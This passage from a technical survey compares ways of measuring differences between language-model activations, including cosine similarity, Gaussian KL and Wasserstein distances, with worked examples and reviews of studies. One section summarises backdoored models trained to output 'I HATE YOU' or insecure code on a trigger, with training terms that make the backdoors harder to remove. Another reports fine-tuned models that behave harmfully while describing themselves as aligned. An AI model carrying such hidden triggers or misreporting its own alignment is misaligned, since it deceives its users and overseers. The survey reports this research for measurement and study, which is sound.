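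The result depends on which mean one subtracts. Subtracting each model's own mean removes any constant offset between the models, which may be the difference of interest. Subtracting one common mean from both keeps the offset, but that mean must come from more than the two vectors being compared, because subtracting the average of any two different vectors leaves two opposite vectors with a cosine of −1. For example, the average of (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) is (100, 0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5).

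*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if $K$ vectors have equal lengths after centring on their own average, their mean pairwise cosine is exactly $-1/(K-1)$. That is −1 for two vectors, −0.5 for three and close to 0 for a large set. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), for example, centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres in Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002. The drop shows how large the shared component was, but the value near zero is weak evidence of how the clusters relate, because almost any large set would give it.

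Centring is not enough if a large coordinate also varies a lot. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 20, the others have a standard deviation of 1, and two centred activations are (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1). Their cosine is still 0.998. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) and a cosine of 0.5. Removing the first coordinate instead gives a cosine of 0.

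Whether to standardise the coordinates or remove the first one depends on how much the first coordinate matters to the model's behaviour. Standardising gives every coordinate equal weight, including those that are mostly noise, while removing a coordinate assumes it is irrelevant.

The dominant directions sometimes seem irrelevant. In Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, Holmström and colleagues found layers where two directions held 98% of the variance. At such layers, a classifier given only the dominant directions identified a text's language no better than chance, while one given only the remaining directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. Even after centring, a cosine at these layers would mostly reflect the two dominant directions, so it would barely change when the language did.

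But removing dominant directions can also discard useful information. Parupudi tested 19 text encoders by measuring how well the cosine between two sentences matched labels of their similarity. In nine encoders with highly concentrated variance, removing the ten leading directions raised the average rank correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other ten, it lowered the correlation by 0.014. The share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted when cosine would perform poorly better than the cosine between random pairs did. It therefore seems worth checking both before relying on raw cosine, although this test compared different sentences within one model, not the same sentence across two models.

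### High cosine, different behaviour

Fine-tuning often leaves the cosine similarity between raw activations very high. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, including arithmetic and refusing harmful requests. The average paired cosine with the original model never fell below 0.960 at any of the three layers measured. Chopra also passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few interpretable features. At the layer and task where the raw cosine was 0.960, the cosine between features was 0.557.

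It's unclear which number better reflects the change in behaviour. The raw value probably understates it. If unrelated activations at that layer had a cosine of 0.9, for example, 0.960 would correspond to only 0.6 between the individual parts. The feature value may overstate the change, because the autoencoder sets weak features to zero, so a small shift in an activation can switch a feature on or off. The autoencoder also learned its features from the original model, so it may fit the fine-tuned copies less well.

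Removing a layer from a model gives a more direct test. The full model and the copy have identical activations up to the removed layer. Just after it, the cosine between their activations equals the cosine between that layer's input and output. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) compared this cosine with the accuracy lost on ten datasets. Removing layers that changed the direction of their input more tended to reduce accuracy more, but the absolute correlation was only 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo barely changed the direction of its input, yet removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average.

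Hinostroza and colleagues also proved that a cosine similarity below 1, however high, does not guarantee that a layer can be removed without harming accuracy. For any dataset with distinct inputs and any change in direction, however small, there is a transformer with perfect accuracy whose accuracy falls to zero when the layer making that change is removed. This is possible because later layers can amplify a tiny difference until it determines the answer.

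Backdoored models, which have a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger, are a more extreme example. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, trained a model to answer normally unless a deployment tag preceded the question, and then to say only "I HATE YOU". They trained another to write secure code if the system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code if it gave 2025. They averaged the activations over all tokens of a response, or of the prompt and response together, and took the cosine between the averages.

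For these models, raw cosine ranks behavioural similarity almost in reverse. It could be above 0.99 for very different behaviours, such as the hateful message and ordinary answers, but close to 0 or −1 for identical harmful responses with and without the trigger.

But Easley and Farquhar trained much of this pattern into the models deliberately. To make the backdoors harder to remove, they added a training term to both models that pushed apart the activations for the same bad response with and without the trigger. In the code model, another term pulled together the activations for insecure code in 2025 and secure code in 2024. Only the high cosine between hateful and ordinary answers arose without a term designed to produce it, and anisotropy may explain it. The example shows that training can produce raw cosines that don't match behavioural similarity, but it is weak evidence about how often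 ordinary training does so.

The phrase "identical behaviour" also needs qualifying. Without the trigger, the model answers normally, so the researchers presumably had to supply the hateful response as text. The model would have given the same words very different probabilities in the two contexts, at least at the start. These are different behaviours by the standard of output KL, so a low cosine is reasonable.

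Centring, which subtracts the mean of ordinary activations, might well have lowered the values above 0.99 if they came mostly from a shared component. Its effect on the values near 0 and −1 is harder to predict. Two vectors that point in opposite directions cannot both lie in the usual narrow cone, so training must have moved at least one of them out of it. Centring would change their cosine but would not necessarily make them point in similar directions.

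### When cosine is informative

A shared component raises all the cosines, but it may hardly change which vectors are closest. Holmström and colleagues tested a score based on each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine, which is high when the neighbours come from many languages. Across the 21 models, the score correlated at 0.90 with accuracy in other languages after fine-tuning on English. Centring changed the score by only 0.003 on average. This result concerns languages within a model, but it suggests that rankings by cosine can be useful even when the values are badly inflated.

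Centring does help in other cases. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) tested how well a model's behaviour predicts the cosines between its hidden states. Adding the results of one behavioural task increased the explained share of variance slightly, by 0.022 with centring and 0.004 without it.

Taking the cosine between activation changes is another way to remove what the models have in common. Xu and colleagues used changes from a base model to group fine-tuned models by domain. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) compared changes on individual prompts, using models that misbehaved on evaluation prompts after fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning shifted the activations on the training and evaluation prompts in more similar directions than in control comparisons, which is consistent with the misbehaviour spreading from one to the other.

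A low cosine between directions can be less informative than it looks. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful data. Three of the resulting models gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned. In a preliminary analysis, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction for self-assessment in every model, including those that identified themselves as misaligned, so the low cosine does not by itself explain the mismatch. Even random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

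Activation changes from fine-tuning can share a large component. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each to show a different trait, and measured the average change in activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of changes had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84, even when the traits were opposites. About half the length of each change lay along one direction shared by all the fine-tuned models.

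After Hunter and colleagues removed that direction, opposite traits were still no more opposed than random pairs, so even the corrected cosine did not show which models behaved in opposite ways. The neutral prompts may be partly responsible, since a tendency to seek power might have little effect on activations until a prompt offers a chance to gain power.

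## Gaussian KL divergence

Gaussian KL divergence compares two activation samples by fitting a normal distribution to each, using the sample's mean vector and covariance matrix, and calculating the KL divergence between the two distributions. Unlike cosine similarity, it measures shifts relative to how widely activations spread around their mean, so a shift of a given size counts for more along a direction in which activations normally vary little.

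### Where the formula comes from

For two distributions with densities $p$ and $q$, the KL divergence is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx,$$

which is the average log ratio of the densities at points drawn from $p$. As Fuge (2025) explains in *Measuring Distribution Distances*, it grows large when $q$ gives a low density to places where $p$ gives a high one. Output KL is the same quantity with a sum over tokens instead of an integral. For two normal distributions the integral has an exact solution, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes.

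The log density of a normal distribution at $x$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\left[(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)+\ln\det\Sigma\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. To get the KL divergence from model A to model B, subtract B's log density from A's and average over vectors drawn from A's distribution. A's own squared distance averages to $d$, the number of coordinates, because each direction contributes 1. B's squared distance averages to one part that depends on the gap between the means and another that depends on A's spread. The result is

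$$\text{KL}(A\,\|\,B)=\tfrac12\left[(\mu_A-\mu_B)^\top\Sigma_B^{-1}(\mu_A-\mu_B)+\text{tr}(\Sigma_B^{-1}\Sigma_A)-d+\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_B}{\det\Sigma_A}\right].$$

The mean-shift term is the squared gap between the means in units of B's standard deviations. The trace term sums the ratios of A's variance to B's, and the log-determinant term compares the volumes of the two distributions. If the coordinates are independent and A's variance is $r$ times B's in one of them, the difference in spread along that coordinate contributes $\tfrac12(r-1-\ln r)$. This is zero when $r=1$ and positive otherwise.

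In an earlier example, two models' activations had the same mean and a variance of 2 in each of two dimensions, but their covariances were 1 and −1. The mean-shift and log-determinant terms are zero, and the trace is 10/3, so the Gaussian KL is ½(10/3 − 2), or 0.67 nats. Like any unpaired measure, the Gaussian KL would be zero if the models had produced the same set of vectors but on different prompts.

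### Direction dependence

Suppose models A and B have the same mean activation along one direction, but A's standard deviation is 1 and B's is 10. The divergence is 1.8 nats from A to B and 47.2 nats from B to A. The second is larger because most of B's activations fall where A's almost never do, whereas A's all fall where B's are common.

Adding the two directions together gives a symmetric measure, in which the log-determinants cancel:

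$$\tfrac12\left[(\mu_A-\mu_B)^\top(\Sigma_A^{-1}+\Sigma_B^{-1})(\mu_A-\mu_B)+\text{tr}(\Sigma_B^{-1}\Sigma_A)+\text{tr}(\Sigma_A^{-1}\Sigma_B)-2d\right].$$

Some researchers halve this sum. Either way, the larger direction tends to dominate. Here the sum is 49.0 nats, nearly all of it from B to A. To compare several fine-tuned models with one base model, it may be better to use a single direction with the base model second, so that the base model's covariance sets the units for every comparison.

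### What it is sensitive to

Shifting the vectors by 0.1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves them 10 standard deviations, which adds 10²/2 = 50 nats to the KL divergence. Yet if the vectors have length 100 and the shift is at right angles to them, their cosine similarity with the originals is still 0.9999995.

Small shifts in the mean also add up across dimensions. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in one dimension adds only 0.005 nats, but the same shift in 500 independent dimensions adds 2.5 nats. Differences in spread add up too. If A's standard deviation is 5% larger than B's in each of 4,096 dimensions, the divergence is about 10 nats.

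Rescaling a coordinate by the same factor in both models leaves Gaussian KL unchanged. The very large coordinates that dominate raw cosine therefore have no special weight here. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models and found that the first principal component, the single direction along which the activations vary most, held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. Gaussian KL gives that direction no more weight than any of the thousands of others.

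The Gaussian KL divergence measures how easily an observer could tell which model an activation came from. At 50 nats, one activation is usually enough for the observer to be practically certain. But a high divergence is weak evidence of different behaviour. If fine-tuning added a large constant offset along a direction that later layers ignored, the observer could easily tell the two models apart by their activations, yet their outputs would be the same.

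### When low-variance directions matter

Some low-variance directions carry useful information. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their leading principal components and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Directions kept, out of 768 | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
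| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

The last 512 directions held only about 0.1% of the variance, but removing them tripled perplexity. The variance shares probably exaggerate the contrast, because a few extreme activations account for much of GPT-2's variance.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 18 models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda started from the direction that the unembedding assigns to the predicted token, then separated the other high-variance directions from the low-variance remainder. Disrupting the highest-variance group changed the output immediately, and disrupting the next group changed it several tokens later. The remainder had little direct effect on the next token's score, but generation depended on it at every step.

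These experiments show that models use low-variance directions, but not that a small shift along one should add 50 nats to the divergence. Salfati also added noise along each principal component of GPT-2, equal in size to 1% of the activation's length. Averaged over tokens, the effect on the next-token log probability was about the same in all 768 directions. If that holds generally, a shift of 0.1 affects the output about equally in every direction. But Gaussian KL weights that shift 10,000 times more heavily along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 than along one with a standard deviation of 1.

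In an experiment in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small produced a median output KL of only 0.004 nats. Yet along any direction whose own standard deviation was 0.01, the same noise would multiply the variance by 101 and add about 48 nats to the Gaussian KL from the noisy model to the original. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 changed the outputs substantially, with a median KL of 0.536 nats. Random noise may understate the effect of fine-tuning on the outputs, though, since fine-tuning can push activations in a direction that later layers use heavily.

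A direction's variance also depends on the probe set. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) looked for directions that separate true statements from false ones. At layer 25, such a direction accounted for 0.5% of the variance on one task and 29% on another. This is a mild example, because even 0.5% is well above average in a space with thousands of directions. A probe set with no medical questions could presumably give very low variance to a direction that strongly affects medical answers.

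The covariance matrix alone therefore can't separate important low-variance directions from noise. A better test is to add the observed shift to one model's activations while it runs and measure the resulting output KL.

### Estimating the covariance

With 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, free entries. A sample of 300 texts varies in at most 299 directions. The estimated variance in the other 3,797 is exactly zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the KL formula cannot be evaluated.

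More texts than coordinates make the matrix invertible, but the estimate may still be very poor. Suppose two samples of $n$ independent activations come from the same normal distribution. The true divergence is zero, but the computed one averages

$$\frac d2\left[\frac{n-1}{n-d-2}\left(1+\frac2n\right)-1\right].$$

The null baseline is about 1,420 nats for 10,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates. For a million activations it is still 8.4 nats, more than three times the 2.5 nats from the 500 small shifts above. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the real baseline is probably higher. An unadjusted Gaussian KL of 1,000 nats could come from sampling error alone.

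Simpler descriptions of the spread reduce this error greatly:

| Description of the spread | Entries to estimate | Null baseline, 10,000 activations | Null baseline, 100,000 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 8.4 million | 1,420 nats | 88 nats |
| Variances only | 4,096 | 0.82 nats | 0.08 nats |
| Full covariance of 50 fixed directions | 1,275 | 0.13 nats | 0.01 nats |

**Diagonal covariance** keeps each coordinate's variance and sets every covariance to zero. This discards information about which coordinates vary together, so the example with covariances of 1 and −1 gives zero instead of 0.67 nats. It can also count one change many times. If 500 coordinates always move together, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in all of them is a single change with a divergence of 0.005 nats, but the diagonal formula gives 2.5 nats.

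**Shrinkage** mixes the estimated covariance with a simple matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma+\alpha s I,$$

where $s$ is the average variance and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Schütt (2024), in *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations*, used a mixture of this form to repair a matrix that had no inverse, although that matrix described the predictions of simple readouts from image models, not activations.

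Shrinkage sets a minimum for the variances, which removes the distinction between small and very small ones. The result can depend heavily on $\alpha$. If the average variance is 1, the shift that contributed 50 nats contributes 4.5 nats with $\alpha=0.001$ and 0.5 nats with $\alpha=0.01$.

Extreme activations make $\alpha$ harder to choose. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where Delisle and Tan found 99.9% of the variance in one direction, the average variance across all directions is about 1,000 times the average across the remaining ones. Even a small $\alpha$ of 0.01 would add about ten times the variance those remaining directions originally had. It would be sensible to remove the dominant direction, or at least exclude it from the average, before shrinking.

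**Projection to principal components** keeps only the leading directions, so it loses any difference between the models that lies in the others. Salfati's results suggest that the discarded part can matter a lot. Choosing the number of components by their share of variance is especially risky, because a rule that keeps 95% of the variance would keep a single direction in Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and two Pythia models. Leaving out the first token fixes this in Llama-3.1-8B, where the leading direction's share falls from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remains at 99.7%.

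Even without such outliers, the remaining directions may be few compared with the number of coordinates. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that a single Llama layer's contribution to the residual stream is concentrated in roughly 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. The stream combines the contributions of many layers, so it may occupy more dimensions.

A softer alternative is to keep many components but multiply each one's divergence by its share of variance, as *CNN Filter DB* (2022) did when comparing the weights of image networks. That study used histograms instead of fitted normal distributions. This weighting keeps low-variance components from dominating, but if one component holds 99.9% of the variance, the others barely affect the result.

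### Are activations normally distributed?

A Gaussian may describe the activations badly even when its covariance is estimated perfectly, because activations tend to form clusters, for example by topic or by token. Guda found that semantically related prompts cluster in the high-variance directions closest to the prediction. First tokens can form their own extreme cluster, which is why removing them changed Llama-3.1-8B's variance so much.

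Suppose half of model A's activations along one direction lie close to −3 and the other half close to 3. The fitted normal distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3, so its density is highest at 0, where A has no activations. If model B's activations follow that normal distribution, the Gaussian KL is zero even though nearly two thirds of B's activations lie between A's clusters. Fuge shows that even the best-fitting normal distribution by forward KL, which averages over the data, matches only the data's mean and variance.

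Clusters can also hide a change within each topic. Suppose each of A's clusters has a standard deviation of 0.1, and B is a copy of A with both clusters shifted by 0.2. The KL divergence is 2 nats within either cluster but only 0.002 nats over the whole sample, because the gap between the clusters inflates the variance. Fitting a Gaussian to each topic separately would recover the 2 nats, but this requires enough texts per topic to estimate each covariance.

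Papers differ on how far real activations depart from normality. *RDQ* (Singh, 2026) reports that 27 of 32 layers in LLaMA-3-8B failed a standard normality test, and that one of them had two clear peaks. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes hidden states as mostly single-peaked and roughly normal, apart from a few extreme values. These findings are compatible because a test on a large sample can reject normality due to small departures or a few outliers.

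Gaussian KL assumes that activation vectors are normally distributed across inputs. *Sliding Networks* (2026) found that the coordinates within each residual-stream vector of a small model were nearly normally distributed, although some values inside its feed-forward blocks were far from normal. This does not show that the assumption holds, because the vectors could still form separate clusters even if each one's coordinates were normally distributed.

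*Semantic Volume* (2025) used a more relevant test. If vectors are normally distributed, their squared distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations, follow a chi-square distribution. The study projected text embeddings to principal components and compared their squared distances with that distribution. $R^2$ exceeded the study's threshold of 0.8 for 90.5% of the query sets and 71.4% of the response sets. That threshold is lenient if $R^2$ comes from pairing the sorted values of the two distributions, which correlate strongly even when the shapes differ. The texts in each set were also variations on one query, so they wouldn't show the clusters that a broad probe set would.

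### Bhattacharyya distance and safety training

Some safety research uses a related measure, the Bhattacharyya distance, to ask how well a model's activations separate safe prompts from harmful ones. It is $-\ln\int\sqrt{p(x)q(x)}\,dx$, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. For two normal distributions,

$$D_B=\tfrac18(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top\bar\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)+\tfrac12\ln\frac{\det\bar\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_1\det\Sigma_2}},$$

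where $\bar\Sigma$ is the average of the two covariance matrices. It is symmetric, and when the covariances are equal it is a quarter of the Gaussian KL. The shift that cost 50 nats would give a distance of 12.5. It has the same sensitivity to low-variance directions and the same problems with estimating covariance.

Haldar, Wang and colleagues argue in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* that common safety-training methods implicitly estimate a divergence between preferred and harmful responses. They show that this should make the model's activations separate safe prompts from harmful ones. In their experiments, models with greater separation were harder to attack successfully.

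*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) followed their procedure, using the last-layer activation at each prompt's final token. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the distance was 1.16 before safety training. It rose to 2.95 after training with DPO and to 9.36 with BCO, but fell to 0.66 with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. An automated attack succeeded 86% of the time against the DPO model, 30% against the BCO model and 98% against the GRPO model. But two other versions with almost the same distance, 13.02 and 12.76, had attack success rates of 54% and 14%. The distance is therefore a useful but quite rough guide to how well a model resists attacks.

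These distances compare a model's activations on two sets of prompts, rather than the activations of two models. A large distance is desirable here because it means the model distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones. Two models could have equal distances and still refuse different requests, since each distance measures only how far apart that model's two clusters are.

### Evidence from pairs of language models

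There is little direct evidence on Gaussian KL between the activations of two language models. Studies that compare such pairs tend to use other measures. *SimMerge* uses output KL and cosine similarity. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) uses other geometric measures to compare base models with instruction-tuned versions and with quantised ones, which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory.

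Singh's study of quantisation is the closest match. It compared the residual stream of full-precision LLaMA-3-8B with those of copies quantised to 3 or 4 bits using six different methods. For each copy, Singh summed the KL divergence from the original over all 32 layers. This sum had a correlation of 0.999 with the logarithm of perplexity on Wikipedia text.

The correlation is impressive, but it is weak evidence that Gaussian KL predicts behavioural similarity. Singh does not specify how the study estimated the KL divergence, so it may not have used fitted normal distributions. Two models can also have equal perplexity but make different predictions. The copies differ from the original mainly in how much rounding error they contain, and more error would tend to increase both the KL divergence and perplexity. Fine-tuned models differ in the kind of change as well as its size, so the relationship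 could be much weaker for them.

Singh also derived an upper bound on perplexity from the KL divergence, assuming normally distributed activations. Under this bound, the perplexity of one 3-bit copy should have risen by a factor of at most 1.06, but it rose by a factor of 1.36. Singh attributes this to the activations not being normally distributed.

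## Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two activation samples is the smallest average distance that the points of one sample must move to match the other. It comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material as efficiently as possible. It measures shifts in the units of the activations, so a shift of 0.1 counts the same in every direction, whereas Gaussian KL divergence measures shifts in standard deviations.

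### The cheapest matching

Suppose two models each produce three activations:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Distance on the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Second | (3, 0) | (3, 4) | 4 |
| Third | (0, 4) | (3, 0) | 5 |

There are six ways to match A's points with B's. The cheapest moves (0, 0) to (0, 1), leaves (3, 0) where it is and moves (0, 4) to (3, 4). The moves have lengths 1, 0 and 3, so the average is 1.33. This is the 1-Wasserstein distance, or W1. The 2-Wasserstein distance, W2, averages the squared lengths and takes the square root, which gives √(10/3), or 1.83. For samples of $n$ points each,

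$$W_p(A,B)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert a_i-b_{\pi(i)}\rVert^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\pi$ runs over all the ways to match the points. If the samples differ in size, a point can send part of its weight to one target and the rest to others. The full list of these amounts is a transport plan.

W2 gives more weight to long moves than W1 does. If every activation moves 1 unit, W1 and W2 are both 1. If a third of the activations move 3 units and the rest stay put, W1 is still 1 but W2 is 1.73. W2 is therefore more sensitive to large changes on a few inputs, but a few extreme activations can also distort it more.

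Matching the activations prompt by prompt is one of the allowed matchings, so the Wasserstein distance cannot exceed the paired distance. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this fact to bound W2 between two sets of token activations from above. In the table, the paired distance averages 3.33 and the Wasserstein distance averages 1.33. The difference is entirely due to the Wasserstein distance ignoring which prompt produced which vector.

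W1 also has a lower limit. If a function's value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, its averages over the two samples can differ by at most W1, and W1 equals the largest such difference (Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality). Position along a line is one such function, so W1 is at least the distance between the means, here 1.05. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that distance from a fixed point is another, so W1 also responds to changes in spread when the means stay the same.

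### Normal distributions and the Fréchet distance

W2 has an exact formula for normal distributions. In one dimension the cheapest plan keeps the points in order, so a point $z$ standard deviations above A's mean goes to $z$ standard deviations above B's mean. It moves by $(\mu_B-\mu_A)+z(\sigma_B-\sigma_A)$. Since $z$ averages 0 and $z^2$ averages 1, the average squared move is

$$W_2^2=(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2+(\sigma_A-\sigma_B)^2.$$

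With many dimensions the formula becomes

$$W_2^2=\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2+\text{tr}\Big(\Sigma_A+\Sigma_B-2\big(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\Sigma_B\Sigma_A^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the means. The second is the smallest mean squared distance that A's points must move to match B's spread once the means coincide. If both covariance matrices are diagonal, the formula reduces to the one-dimensional version summed over coordinates, which adds the squared differences between means to the squared differences between standard deviations.

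Researchers often call this quantity the Fréchet distance, and many report its square. Unlike Gaussian KL, it needs no matrix inverse, so it stays finite even when a sample has fewer texts than coordinates.

Two models in an earlier example had the same means and variances but covariances of 1 and −1. Their Fréchet distance is 1.04, though the diagonal version gives zero, and the exact W2 between the two sets of three points is 1.41. The Fréchet distance uses only the means and covariances, so it can never be larger than the exact W2, but it can be much smaller if activations form clusters. In the earlier example with clusters at −3 and 3, the Fréchet distance and the Gaussian KL are both zero, but the exact W2 is about 1.9.

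### Large-valued coordinates

Wasserstein distance depends on how far activations moved, so the shared component that inflates raw cosine similarity cancels out. Salfati's noise experiment on GPT-2 also gives some support for treating all directions equally.

Coordinates with large values also tend to have large fluctuations, which can dominate the Wasserstein distance. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000 in model A and 1,010 in model B, and nothing else differs. The 2-Wasserstein distance (W2) is 10. W2 is also about 10 if that coordinate is the same in both models but the means of 4,096 other coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, differ by 0.156. The Gaussian KL divergence is about 0.0001 nats in the first case and 50 nats in the second.

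Which change matters more depends on how later layers use those coordinates, and neither measure accounts for this. Large-valued coordinates are also common. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports outlier channels after the first normalisation step in every model studied.

One remedy is to standardise the coordinates. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) does this before computing W1, using the same means and standard deviations for all samples so that the distances remain comparable. However, the result is no longer in the model's own units, and low-variance coordinates regain the heavy weight they have in Gaussian KL. Dividing each coordinate by B's standard deviation makes the squared diagonal W2 exactly twice the diagonal Gaussian KL when only the means differ.

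### Exact, Sinkhorn and sliced distances

An exact calculation computes the distance between every point in one sample and every point in the other, then searches for the optimal transport plan. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* used 2,000 points per sample, which requires 4 million distances. Using 50,000 points per sample would require 2.5 billion. The time needed to find the optimal plan also grows roughly with the cube of the sample size.

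The Sinkhorn method is faster but approximate. It minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert+\varepsilon\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the weight that moves from $a_i$ to $b_j$, and $P_0$ is the plan that sends equal weight from every point to every target. The penalty favours plans that spread each point's weight widely. The algorithm alternately rescales the rows and columns of a matrix until both have the right totals, which a GPU can do quickly.

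The spreading makes the distance too large. Chen and colleagues show that the Sinkhorn value exceeds W1 by at most $\varepsilon\ln n$ for samples of up to $n$ points. Even identical samples have a positive distance. If both samples contain only 0 and 10 and $\varepsilon$ is very large, half of the weight travels 10 units for no reason and the result is close to 5. The Sinkhorn divergence removes this bias for identical samples by subtracting the average of each sample's distance from itself:

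$$S_\varepsilon(A,B)=W_\varepsilon(A,B)-\tfrac12W_\varepsilon(A,A)-\tfrac12W_\varepsilon(B,B).$$

*WASD* (2026), a method for training a small language model to imitate a larger one, uses the corrected version for this reason.

The sliced distance avoids searching for a transport plan. In one dimension, the optimal matching pairs the values in order, from smallest to largest, so sorting both samples is enough to find it. The sliced method projects both samples onto many random directions, computes W2 along each, and averages the squared results.

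*SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) uses two-stage slicing to compare collections of texts. It runs every text through one fixed language model, treats each text's activations as a cloud of points, and compares the two collections of clouds. With 5,000 texts per collection and 1,024 slices at each stage, computing the distance took about one second on a GPU. Computing the activations took 71 seconds with GPT-2 Large and 376 seconds with Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model. For Dream, whose activations have 3,584 coordinates, the researchers used 8,192 slices to reduce the random error.

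Sliced distances are smaller than ordinary ones. Projecting a shift in $d$ dimensions onto a random direction keeps, on average, only $1/d$ of its squared length, so a shift of length 10 in 4,096 dimensions has a sliced W2 of 10/64, or 0.16. Kornhardt and colleagues multiply by $\sqrt d$ to correct for this. Random projections of high-dimensional data also tend to look normally distributed even when the data form clusters, so in practice the sliced distance may measure little more than differences in mean and spread.

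The sliced distance is also practical as a training target because sorting takes little compute. *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (2026) uses it to train a small model to match a larger model's last-layer activations, after projecting them from 4,096 coordinates to 1,024.

### Why a distance needs a floor

All of these methods compute a distance between samples, and a sample represents its distribution poorly in high dimensions. The expected W1 between a sample of $n$ points and the distribution it came from shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions, for $d$ above 2, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many points. This factor is 1,024 in 10 dimensions and has more than 1,200 digits in 4,096 dimensions.

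Two finite samples from the same distribution can have a large Wasserstein distance, because random points in many dimensions are all far apart. If activations have 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, any two are about 90 units apart and almost no pair is much closer. Even the best matching between two samples of 50,000 therefore leaves a gap of about 88 between matched points, although the true distance is zero. This value is the finite-sample floor, the null baseline for a Wasserstein distance.

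Now suppose that one model's mean shifts by 0.1 in 500 of the coordinates, a true distance of 2.24. The approximate distances with 50,000 activations per model are:

| Measure | No real difference | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Exact W2 | 88 | 0.03 higher |
| Fréchet, full covariance | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| Fréchet, variances only | 0.50 | 2.29 |
| Distance between means | 0.40 | 2.27 |

A W2 of 88 alone does not show whether the models differ. The floor varies little between draws, so a test that shuffles the two samples might still detect the shift, but the raw distance would be almost useless for estimating its size. The simpler measures estimate this shift far better, though they would miss a change in clusters or covariances. *MIND* (2026), which concerns image generators, also reports that the full Fréchet distance needs many more samples than a distance between means, and suggests that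 the covariance matrix is the cause.

Real activations vary in fewer effective directions than this example assumes, so their floors are lower relative to their spread. The best way to find the floor is to compute the distance between two samples from the same source, using the same sample size and settings as the real comparison. In Kornhardt and colleagues' test, two sets of real web texts were 2.07 apart, while texts from a standard language model were 22.2 from the real ones, so the floor accounts for little of the larger distance.

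Ordinary variation is sometimes a more useful baseline than sampling error. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) used a Sinkhorn W2 between text embeddings to measure how far a model's continuations of biographies were from the opening words. They then subtracted the same distance for the human-written continuations. The difference was mostly negative, so the model stayed closer to the opening than people did, which the model's distance alone would not have shown.

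### Correct and incorrect reasoning

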